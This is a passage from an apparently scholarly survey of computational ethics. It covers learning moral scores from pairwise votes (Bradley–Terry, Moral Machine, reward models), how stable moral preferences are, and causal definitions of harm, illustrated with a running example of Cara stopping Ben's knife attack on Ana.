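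If all the strengths start at 1, A's new strength is 170 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.7. B gets 0.6 and D gets 0.7. Only the ratios matter, so we can rescale after each round to keep B at 1:

| Round | A | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.01 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Final | 6.15 | 1.17 | 1 |

Taking logarithms gives scores of 1.82 for A, 0.16 for D and 0 for B. According to these scores, 86% of people would choose A over B, 84% would choose A over D, and 54% would choose D over B. The actual figures were 90%, 80% and 50%. The voters were evenly divided between B and D, but the program ranks D higher because D did better against A than B did.

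The example reflects a general result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a model with unlimited data and a separate score for each option ranks the options by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative. In the example, that chance is 85% for A, 35% for D and 30% for B.

The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the researchers include. Suppose they add C, which is almost identical to B but has one more bruise. People choose A over C by 91 to 9, B over C by 100 to 0, and D over C by 55 to 45. B now has 160 wins and D has 125, so B moves above D, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar options must be to count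 as close.

A's strength is about six times B's, but this doesn't make A six times as good. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) makes this objection to a parallel project on kidney exchange, which used such strengths as measures of social benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't make the young patient worth nine times as much. The scores measure how predictable the votes are. If everyone prefers a $9,900 robbery to a $10,000 one, and there are no other votes to fit, the best-fitting difference in scores is infinite.

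The model fits the votes from the small-improvement argument poorly. Suppose people are evenly divided between B and D, and between B and D+, but all prefer D+ to D. The best-fitting scores predict that 68% would choose D+ over B, 68% would choose B over D, and only 82% would choose D+ over D. Because the model puts all three endings on one line, it predicts a majority preference for D+ over B that doesn't exist and understates the unanimous preference for D+ over D.

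### A split population and a close call

An even vote between B and D can have very different causes. Perhaps all 100 people find the choice so close that they might as well toss a coin. Or perhaps 50 are sure that the stabbing is worse and 50 are sure that the robbery is worse. The Bradley–Terry scores are the same in both cases. Asking each person twice would show the difference:

| | Everyone tosses a coin | Two firm camps |
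|---|---|---|
| First vote | 50 for B, 50 for D | 50 for B, 50 for D |
| Choose B both times | About 25 | 50 |
| Choose D both times | About 25 | 50 |
| Switch | About 50 | 0 |

Halpern and colleagues report a more general version of this result. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but two can reveal the whole mix of preferences under mild conditions. They also mention evidence that the time people take to answer carries information about how strongly they prefer one option.

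The difference matters to anyone who cares about how benefits are distributed. In Halpern and colleagues' example, one option gives everybody 2 units of utility, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first.

An even vote could also mean that people consider B and D incomparable, or on a par. Asking them twice wouldn't detect this, because they might switch answers as often as people who find the two equally good. Researchers would also have to ask about D+.

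*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) helps with some of this by replacing the logistic curve with one that can have flat parts, so two outcomes with different scores can each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The program can then return a tie when it has too few votes to rank the pair. But this gives 50% yet another meaning, and the program still needs a separate record of which meaning applies.

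A single scale also hides majority cycles. Three people can each have a consistent ranking and still produce a majority for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. No set of scores can match all three majorities. Halpern and colleagues discuss methods that keep the pairwise votes and choose a lottery over the options instead of scoring them. When the votes form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among the options in the cycle.

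### The Moral Machine and its successors

The best-known attempt to learn moral scores from votes used the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when every option kills someone. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a car's brakes have failed. If it goes straight, it will hit a wall and kill the three people inside, including a young girl. If it swerves, it will kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing against the light. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the site had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time its creators published their main results.

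Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these comparisons, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could make such decisions. It has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons from each voter.
2. Estimate how much weight each voter gives to features such as the number, age, gender and species of the victims.
3. Combine the voters' models into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary to work out how the voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

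They intended the last step only for cases where the car had no technical way out and the law didn't settle the matter.

The choice of voting rule would normally be controversial, because different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Even under a single rule, removing losing options can change the winner. Suppose half the voters rank five options *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. Under the Borda rule, which gives more points for higher places, *x* beats *y* by 6 points to 5. If *u* and *v* are removed, *y* beats *x* by 3 points to 2.

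Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their system avoids the first problem. In their summary model, the option with the highest typical utility wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all voters and all options equally and never penalises an option for gaining support. Under the Borda rule, removing losing options doesn't change the winner either. Holding the vote therefore amounts to picking the option with the highest typical utility.

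But these results depend on the summary model, which gives every option one typical utility plus the same amount of random variation. In effect, it represents society as a single, somewhat inconsistent person, which hides any split between two camps with firm views. The individual models probably weren't very precise either, since Noothigattu and colleagues suggest collecting a few dozen comparisons per voter but had an average of 14.

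Critics objected to using the results as a guide to what is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* points out that a benchmark built this way treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar point about another team that used Bayesian statistics to infer the utilities behind people's answers. It adds that leaving out race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice by the designers. The first criticism doesn't apply to a program that only models people's judgements, but such a program would need to reproduce people's prejudices, including those the designers left out.

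*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses the data, fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model with 24 feature weights to each country's answers and treating 137 countries as the voters. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model correctly predicts less than 50% of the answers it was trained on. The accuracy requirement is very weak, because random guessing would get about 50% right.

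Reward models, which developers use to train language models, have largely replaced the voting system as a way of learning from comparisons. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to score responses so that the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices. Developers usually fit one set of scores for everyone, rather than a separate model of each voter as in the voting system. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers also reduce each pair's votes to the majority's choice before fitting the scores, so a 51–49 vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

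Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that scoring options by adding up weighted features can rank two of them the wrong way round even if everyone prefers the same one. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

ETHICS, a dataset from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), was an early test of whether language models could learn such scores from text. In its utilitarianism task, a model sees two short scenarios and has to give the more pleasant one a higher number. According to *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024), the task has about 23,000 pairs and excludes sets of scenarios on which annotators substantially disagreed. Excluding them makes the answers more reliable but leaves out comparisons like B and D. The task is also about one person's wellbeing, so it doesn't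 test whether a model can weigh Ana's interests against Ben's.

In 2020, language models trained on the whole dataset had what its makers called "low but promising performance", but those models are now several generations old. Newer tests such as CORDA use moral dilemmas instead. Researchers can also estimate utilities from the choices a general-purpose language model makes.

### Learning reasons from cases

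Other programs learn why one act is better than another, rather than a score for each outcome. In GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, experts first choose the ethically relevant features of a field, such as preventing harm to a patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. They then judge a set of cases. Each possible act has a whole number for each feature, usually from −2 to 2, showing how far the act satisfies or violates it.

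In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) give an example with two acts. The first scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, and the second scores −1 and 2. If the experts choose the second act, the program could infer that a gain of 3 in autonomy justifies a loss of 2 in preventing harm. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general rules, to find roughly the most general principle that fits all the cases. People can read the principle and object to it, but someone has to remove any contradictions between the cases before the search begins.

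Alcaraz and colleagues propose an alternative that can learn from contradictory cases. In their model, each reason for or against an option has a weight, and other facts can raise, lower or cancel that weight. They illustrate it with someone who has promised their mother to eat a piece of cake while a hungry niece looks on:

| Fact | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | For eating the cake | 2, cancelled because the mother releases them from it |
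| Their own pleasure | For eating the cake | 2 |
| The niece's hunger | For giving it away | 3 |
| The niece's pleasure | For giving it away | 2 |
| The niece stole a toy earlier | Against giving it away | 3, lowered to 1 because she is sorry |

Eating the cake gets 2 and giving it away gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so they should give it away. If the mother hadn't released them, both options would get 4 and either would be permissible. If the niece also weren't sorry, giving the cake away would get only 2, and they should eat it.

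The program learns the weights with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. It starts with ten identical lists of weights. It then checks how many training cases each list gets right, combines parts of the better lists, and changes some weights at random. It repeats these steps for 100 generations.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the program on artificial cases. They generated a random network of reasons, computed the permissible options in 500 cases, and trained the program on 200 of them. With 50 considerations in the network, the program got about 90% of the other 300 cases right. Accuracy remained at 90% or higher even when each training answer had a 40% chance of being replaced with a random one.

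However, most of that accuracy came from telling the program in advance which facts counted for and against each option. With every consideration weighted equally, it still got 62–73% of cases right, depending on the formula for combining weights. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate that good weights add 30–40 percentage points, but their results show a gain of only 22–28. In a real application, experts would have to supply the structure, and errors would probably be less random than those in the test.

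Both programs still weigh every consideration against all the others. The second adds up all the reasons, so it always ranks the available options completely. Its advantage over a fixed utility is that it can count the same fact differently in different circumstances and report why. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which Anderson and Anderson co-wrote, proposes a broader approach in which judgements about cases and general principles are adjusted to each other until they cohere, instead of treating either as fixed.

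### Whether people's answers are stable enough to learn from

All of these methods need people to give roughly the same answer tomorrow as today. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in two studies by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and the researchers changed the layout to make the repetition less obvious. They analysed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, after excluding those who had answered fewer than 300 questions.

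Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on easy pairs, but departed from it about 10–18% of the time on controversial ones. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, with a weight for each feature of the patients. On controversial pairs, people were less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the model predicts (the correlation between consistency and the gap in scores was 0.43).

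The repeated questions also help to distinguish disagreement between people from individual indecision. In one pair, the first patient had an elderly dependent and had waited longer, while the second would gain ten more years of life. The answers divided 53% to 47%, yet participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had chosen at random, that figure would have been about 60%. So this near tie came mostly from people who held fairly steady but different views, which a single pooled score would hide.

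Models trained on different sessions by the same person agreed on about 80–85% of all possible pairs. Models of different people agreed on 73–80%, which is surprisingly close. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed on only 88–90% of pairs.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and eight features per patient. Of 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The models fitted to each session became less similar over time, though the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

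This instability made people harder to predict. A neural version of the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. GPT-2, fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, had a gap of only 5 points but made more errors for every group. Both models are small and old by current standards. A larger one might predict better, but it couldn't determine which of two contradictory answers a person meant.

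The more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features and gave more weight to the one they considered most important. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought, which would make the change an improvement. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

Other kinds of dilemma produce similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants about sacrificing some people to save others, then repeated the questions 6–8 days later. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.66. On average, 14% of participants made a judgement in one session that they didn't make in the other. The researchers acknowledge that some of this inconsistency may be measurement error.

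Interviews suggest that the usual scoring formulas also leave out part of how people decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 members of the public explained how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, some cared about time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5–10 years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A score that adds a fixed amount for each year or dependent can't represent either rule. Four people changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

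A programmer can build such rules into the model. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) does this with rules that people had reported using, and finds that the resulting models are accurate and easier to interpret than the alternatives. Some of the evidence comes from simulated people who followed the same kinds of rules, which gave the new models an advantage. The study also used real choices from 15 people in one experiment and 40 in another.

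### Whether preferences represent values

Even perfectly stable choices might represent people's values poorly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that too much AI research treats preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a utility leaves out. Two people could both prefer A to B, one because Cara prevented a worse harm and the other because Ben deserved to be hurt. They would vote the same way here but disagree about a story in which Cara hurts Ben after he has dropped the knife.

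Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single utility cannot represent values that people can't or won't trade against each other. They suggest alternatives such as partial orders, several utilities at once, and CP-nets.

Another objection is that choices don't determine utilities without an assumption about how people choose. Many AI researchers assume that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(*βU*), where *U* is its utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with *βU* as the score. But if we reverse the signs of both *β* and *U*, every prediction stays the same. The votes therefore fit two explanations equally well: people try to pick the outcome they consider better, or they have the opposite values and try to pick the outcome they consider worse. Almost nobody believes the second explanation,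 but we can't reject it using the votes alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems that act on people's behalf to be guided by standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of by preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. This part of the argument is less relevant to a program that only predicts moral judgements, because the program has to match what people think, whether or not their judgements meet those standards.

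The best reply to the remaining objections is that a utility can be useful without fully describing anyone's values. A hospital with one kidney and two patients has to choose between them, and a score that predicts how people would choose is informative even if it omits their reasons. The programmer can also include the reasons in the description of each outcome, as in the weighted-reasons model, and use the number only for the final comparison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this, accepting learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure their values on a common scale.

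Studies that force a choice are badly designed to measure how much of moral judgement meets that condition. Six of the 20 people in the kidney interviews were unsure of their judgements, but a survey with only two buttons would have recorded a preference from each of them. Adding a third button for "neither is better", and then offering a slightly improved version of one option, would show where people stop being willing to make trade-offs. A programmer could then give numbers to the outcomes that people compare and leave the others unranked.

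## Computing what else could have happened

Whether a program has a partial ranking of outcomes or a number for each one, it can judge Cara only by applying them to things that never happened. This takes four steps. In ending A, where Cara twists Ben's arm and bruises it, they go like this:

1. List what Cara could have done instead. She could have done nothing, or shouted to Ana to hand over her savings.
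2. Predict how each alternative would have ended. Doing nothing leads to B, where Ben stabs Ana. Shouting leads to D, where he leaves with her money.
3. Compare those endings with what happened. A is better than both, if losing one's savings is worse than a bruise.
4. Draw a verdict. Nothing Cara could have done would have turned out better, so people shouldn't hold the bruise against her.

Only the comparison uses the ranking, but a mistake in any other step can also make the verdict wrong. If Cara could have locked the door before Ben came in, and the program's list of her options leaves that out, the program will excuse a bruise that she could have avoided.

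### Finding the alternatives

Stories seldom mention what the characters could have done, so a program has to infer it. PERSONATE, which Holmes and Winston describe in *Character-Building Stories*, does this with means-ends rules. Two of its rules are about getting hold of things:

| Strategy | Goal | Prerequisite | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | X has Z | Y has Z | X takes Z from Y |
| Request | X has Z | Y has Z | X asks Y for Z |

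Amy, the girl who steals food, also asks Jeff for his ball, and he gives it to her. PERSONATE matches her request with the means in the second rule and infers that she wanted the ball. It then looks for other rules with the same goal. Jeff has the ball, so the prerequisite for theft is also met, and the program concludes that Amy could have stolen it.

PERSONATE uses the option Amy didn't take to judge her character. It compares her with four personas. She can't be the Conformist, who never breaks the law, because she stole the food. The Thief, who only knows how to steal, doesn't explain why she asked Jeff. The Opportunist, who has no scruples, fits everything she did. So does Robin Hood, who never steals for personal gain, because the food was for a friend. But Amy didn't steal the ball, which would have been for personal gain, so the program rates Robin Hood the better match. It predicts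 that if she wants a toy robot, she will ask for it.

One avoided theft is weak evidence that Amy acts on principle, since she may have asked only because it was easier. The paper also works through only one story, with handwritten personas and goals that take a single step to achieve.

The same kind of rule could generate Cara's alternatives. If her goal is that Ben doesn't stab Ana, one rule might produce twisting his arm, if he is within reach, and another might produce telling Ana to pay. Matching on goals keeps the list short by excluding irrelevant alternatives, such as Cara wearing a different coat. But it also excludes doing nothing, which doesn't serve her goal but is the alternative that excuses her, so the program has to add inaction to every list. The problem is worse in Ben's case, because people blame him for not giving up his goal. If that goal is to get Ana's money, the rules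 produce only other ways of getting it, such as asking.

A program also has to decide which consequences of each alternative to follow up. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) adopts the philosopher Hansson's principle of looking for the probable developments that would be hardest to defend morally. That is sensible, but the program needs some measure of what is bad before it starts looking, as in the case of the captain who threw his wife overboard. In the paper's program, people supply the actions and their possible results by hand.

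### Predicting with equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations that says how each variable depends on others. For the knife story, let each variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Attack = 1
- Twist = Attack
- Wound = 1 if Attack = 1 and Twist = 0, otherwise 0
- Bruise = Twist

The value of Attack is set outside the model and determines every other value in it. Ben attacks, so Cara twists his arm. Ana has no wound and Ben has a bruise, which is ending A.

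To work out what would have happened if Cara had done nothing, the program deletes the equation for Twist, sets Twist to 0, and recomputes the rest. Attack is still 1, so Wound becomes 1 and Bruise becomes 0, which is ending B. Computer scientists call this an intervention.

The program has to delete the equation because, according to the second line, Cara twists Ben's arm exactly when he attacks. If the program kept the equation and were told that she hadn't twisted his arm, it would infer that Ben hadn't attacked and that Ana was safe, so Cara would seem to have hurt him for nothing. An intervention changes what Cara did but leaves Ben's attack in place.

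We can use the same equations to judge Ben. Setting Attack to 0 removes both the wound and the bruise, so in ending A the bruise depends on his act as well as on hers.

### Two definitions of harm

The simplest way to use these predictions is to count an act as harming someone if they would have been better off without it. That rule fails in an example from the philosophical literature. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but hardly anyone would say Batman harmed him.

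Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, solve this with a default utility, meaning a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. In their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person's outcome is below the default.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his outcome isn't below the default. It would be if he were Batman's caddy and got new clubs every season. Similarly, a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

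The definition adds a third condition for "strict harm", which is that the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse for that person.

By this definition Cara harms Ben in ending A, because he has a bruise, he could expect not to have one, and her act caused it. It is even strict harm, because he would have been unhurt if she had done nothing. This is correct, since people who approve of what Cara did can agree that she hurt him. But the definition covers only one person at a time, and the verdict on Cara depends on comparing Ben's bruise with Ana's wound.

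Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much harm an act does. They use a default action instead of a default utility. If *a* is the act, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome and *ā* the default action, the harm is:

> h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *y\** runs over the outcomes that the default action might have had, and P is the chance of each, given what actually happened. The program works out how much better off the person would have been in each case and averages the results. Cases where the default would have been worse count as zero, so they can't cancel out the harm.

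Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. For 100 patients:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

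If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and no treatment is the default, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. A program that compared only recovery rates would rate the treatments equally, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first.

The figure of 0.1 depends on the death rates and on the causal model, which assumes that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. If they would all have died without treatment, the harm is 0, and if they would all have recovered, it is 0.2. An ordinary trial would show 80 recoveries in all three cases.

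Richens and colleagues also had a program choose the act with the highest utility after subtracting the harm multiplied by a chosen weight. They tried this on a statistical model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. With a weight of 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the best dose, accepting 2% less improvement in symptoms reduced the expected harm by 90%. Harm here means only that a patient's symptoms end up worse than with no drug, so side effects don't count.

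### When someone else would have done it

Suppose Ben stabs Ana, but a second attacker, Dan, was standing behind him and would have given her the same wound a moment later if Ben hadn't. Philosophers call this preemption. Dan stabs Ana only if he is there and Ben hasn't stabbed her, and Ana is wounded if either of them stabs her.

| | Ben stabs | Dan stabs | Ana has a wound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
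| Remove Ben's act and recompute everything | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove Ben's act but keep Dan's inaction fixed | No | No | No |

By the simple comparison in the second row, Ben didn't harm Ana, since she would have had the wound anyway. Beckers and colleagues avoid this absurd verdict with a definition of causation that lets the program hold some variables at their actual values while it changes others. The third row holds fixed the fact that Dan didn't stab anyone. Ana is then unhurt without Ben's act, so Ben caused the wound and harmed her. In their own example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him.

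The formula above also gives zero for Ben. Richens and colleagues therefore give a second version, which follows only some of the causal paths in the model. If the programmer blocks the path from Ben's act to Dan's, Dan stays inactive and the harm is the full difference between being wounded and being unhurt.

The equations don't always determine which paths to block, so somebody has to choose. In one example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve, a better thief, from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The equations are identical apart from the names of the variables, but Richens and colleagues think that Alice harmed Bob only in the first case. They block the path through Eve in the first case and leave it open in the second, because Alice fired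 to prevent the torture. That is a good reason, but it depends on her motive, which isn't in the equations. Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets the programmer tailor the result.

Holding variables fixed correctly counts what Ben did as harm, but it can also give the wrong verdict, as Richens and colleagues illustrate with a drowning soldier. His officer doesn't try to rescue him, and an enemy sharpshooter kills him. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, the imagined rescue succeeds. The officer's inaction then counts as causing the death, and so as harm, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

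In both papers, the researchers check their definitions against their own intuitions about examples like these. A program that models moral judgement would need data on how many people share those intuitions.

### The choice of baseline

The two definitions disagree about Cara in ending B, where she does nothing and Ben stabs Ana. They disagree because of the baseline, the alternative that the program uses to decide whether someone was harmed.

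The program can find that Ben harmed Ana only if the default utility is higher than her utility with a stab wound. But Ana is then also below the default when the program judges Cara, who caused the wound by doing nothing instead of twisting the arm, so the program must find that Cara harmed Ana too. The programmer can't lower the default to clear Cara without also clearing Ben. Richens and colleagues make this objection with a new version of the golf clubs story, in which a thief robs Bob because Alice hasn't given Bob a club to scare the thief away.

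With a default action, the programmer can treat a passer-by and a bodyguard differently. If Cara is a passer-by, her default is to do nothing. Doing nothing can't be harmful compared with itself, so she failed to help Ana but didn't harm her. If Cara is Ana's bodyguard, her default is to protect Ana, so doing nothing was harmful. This seems closer to how people talk, but the programmer has to specify the bodyguard's duty.

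Beckers and colleagues also object that the formula can miss harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the disease. If prescribing the standard medicine is the default action, the formula counts no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default doesn't have to be what a good doctor would do, and that here it should be no treatment. That gives the right result, but only because someone already knew the right result when choosing the default. Neither paper has a general method for choosing it.

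The list of alternatives can matter just as much. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. It steers into a safety fence instead, which injures Bob, the driver, less than the collision would have. Its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to react, so the program chooses only between the fence and doing nothing. Hitting the fence harmed Bob but, with only those two options, didn't strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, and that he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition can't settle who is right, but it shows that the disagreement is about whether the model should include that option.

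In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers measure harm by how far the actual outcome falls below the lower of the default and the alternative. The program uses the alternative that gives the highest figure. If the customary tip is 20%, the default tip on a $50 bill is $10, so a customer who leaves $4 but could have left $30 harms the waiter by $6.

The measure no longer distinguishes the two treatments when it uses the worst figure. If survival is the default, 20 of the 100 patients die under treatment 1, and 16 of those would have survived with treatment 2. The numbers are the same with the treatments swapped, so the average harm is 0.16 for each. Richens and colleagues argue that when people ask whether a medicine is harmful, they usually want a comparison with no treatment, not with the best treatment for each patient.

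### Judging a choice before its outcome is known

When Cara reaches for Ben's arm, she doesn't know whether she will be in time. Suppose her attempt has an 80% chance of leading to outcome A and a 20% chance of leading to outcome C, where Ana has a stab wound and Ben has a bruise. If C happens, the result is worse than if she had done nothing, yet few people would say she chose badly.

Hansson's procedure for such cases is hypothetical retrospection. The person deciding imagines looking back from each way that things could turn out, and asks whether the decision was flawed given what they knew when they made it. Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program. For every possible result of every action, it constructs an argument that the action was acceptable. A result of a rival action defeats that argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

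1. Did this result turn out worse than the rival's?
2. Was this action expected to turn out worse than the rival action?

If acting was the better bet, an objection to it fails even when it leads to C. Doing nothing would have led to B, which is better than C, but it was the worse bet. An objection to doing nothing succeeds, because B is worse than A and doing nothing was also the worse bet. Acting is therefore acceptable however it turns out. If no action passed this test, the program would choose the one with the highest chance of a result that nobody could object to.

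A ranking of harms isn't enough to work out which action has the better expected outcome. Let a stab wound have badness *w* and a bruise *b*. Doing nothing has an expected badness of *w*, while acting has an expected badness of *b* + 0.2*w*. Acting is therefore better only if *w* is more than 1.25 times *b*, but a ranking shows only that *w* is greater than *b*. A program with a set of possible scorings could still conclude that acting is better if every scoring made the wound at least twice as bad as the bruise.

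Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an imaginary university library. A student starts revising the night before a test. The library's system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It could recommend the book to the student, but that would use the others' data without their permission. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, with a 5% chance that the others find out.

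| What matters | Choice |
|---|---|
| The student passing (+1) | Recommend |
| Passing (+1) and the others finding out (−1) | Recommend |
| Passing (+1) and the others finding out (−5) | Don't recommend |
| The same two, but the others finding out matters immeasurably more | Don't recommend |
| Passing (+1) and a rule against misusing data | Don't recommend |

In the first three rows, the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility. In the third, recommending scores 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29 and not recommending scores 0.30. With one theory and one scale of utility, the action with the highest expected utility can never fail the second question, and any action with lower expected utility has at least one result that fails both questions. Apart from ties, the procedure must therefore agree with expected utility. It also provides a reason that people can follow and a way to combine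 utilities with duties.

The last row is such a combination. The rule defeats every argument for recommending the book. The argument for not recommending it is unacceptable only if the student fails the test, which has a 70% chance, so it is acceptable 30% of the time and wins.

For the fourth row, the program uses utility classes, which work like Badea's layers of values. Kolker and colleagues warn that a higher class takes priority however unlikely its outcomes are. If wounds were in a higher class than bruises, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of a wound would justify causing any number of bruises, even if the bruises were certain to happen.

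The planning program that Kolker and colleagues published in 2025 applies the same two questions to plans with many steps. It first uses Pareto optimisation to drop any plan that is clearly worse than another. It then compares the remaining plans in hindsight, considering every course that events could take under each one. For every objection that remains after a course of events, the program adds the probability of that course to the plan's total, and it then chooses the plan with the lowest total.

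One test case was Hal, the diabetic who could take Carla's insulin. In this version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes he goes without insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance once hers is gone.

| What the program considers | Hal's plan | Total for objections |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equally | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Take the insulin | 0 |
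| Both equally, and a ban on stealing | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare first, and a ban on stealing without compensation | Take it and leave as much money as possible | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues observe that the total partly recovers when Hal can pay for the insulin. But the last row also puts Hal's welfare above Carla's, and that change alone took the total from 0.109 to 0, so the payment may not explain the recovery. They judge the results against their own intuitions and didn't ask anyone else. Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the number of possible courses can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, so they recommend the method for small problems.

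### Intentions

None of these methods considers why Cara acted, except where a programmer uses her reasons to choose a path or a baseline. The doctrine of double effect makes intention part of the test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, state it as a list of requirements that a computer can check by proving them. Here is how they apply to Cara:

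| Requirement | Cara twists Ben's arm |
|---|---|
| The act isn't forbidden | Met, unless the program has a flat rule against hurting people |
| Its net goodness is above a set threshold | Met, if preventing the wound outweighs the bruise by enough |
| She intends the good effects and none of the bad ones | Met, if she only wants to disarm him |
| The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones | Doubtful |
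| She would rather not have to do it | Met, if she would otherwise have left him alone |

The fourth requirement depends on details missing from the story. If the twist loosens Ben's grip and the bruise appears later, the bruise is a side effect. But if he drops the knife because his arm hurts, the pain is the means of saving Ana, and the doctrine forbids the twist, which almost everyone would allow. A programmer could avoid this result by not listing brief pain as a harm, but that is another decision about what to include in the description.

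For the second requirement, a goodness function gives every effect a number, and the program adds up the numbers. The last requirement is new, since the researchers' earlier program covered only the others. Cara has to want to be in a different situation, one with an action that isn't forbidden and has no bad effects, and she has to believe that she wouldn't twist Ben's arm in such a situation.

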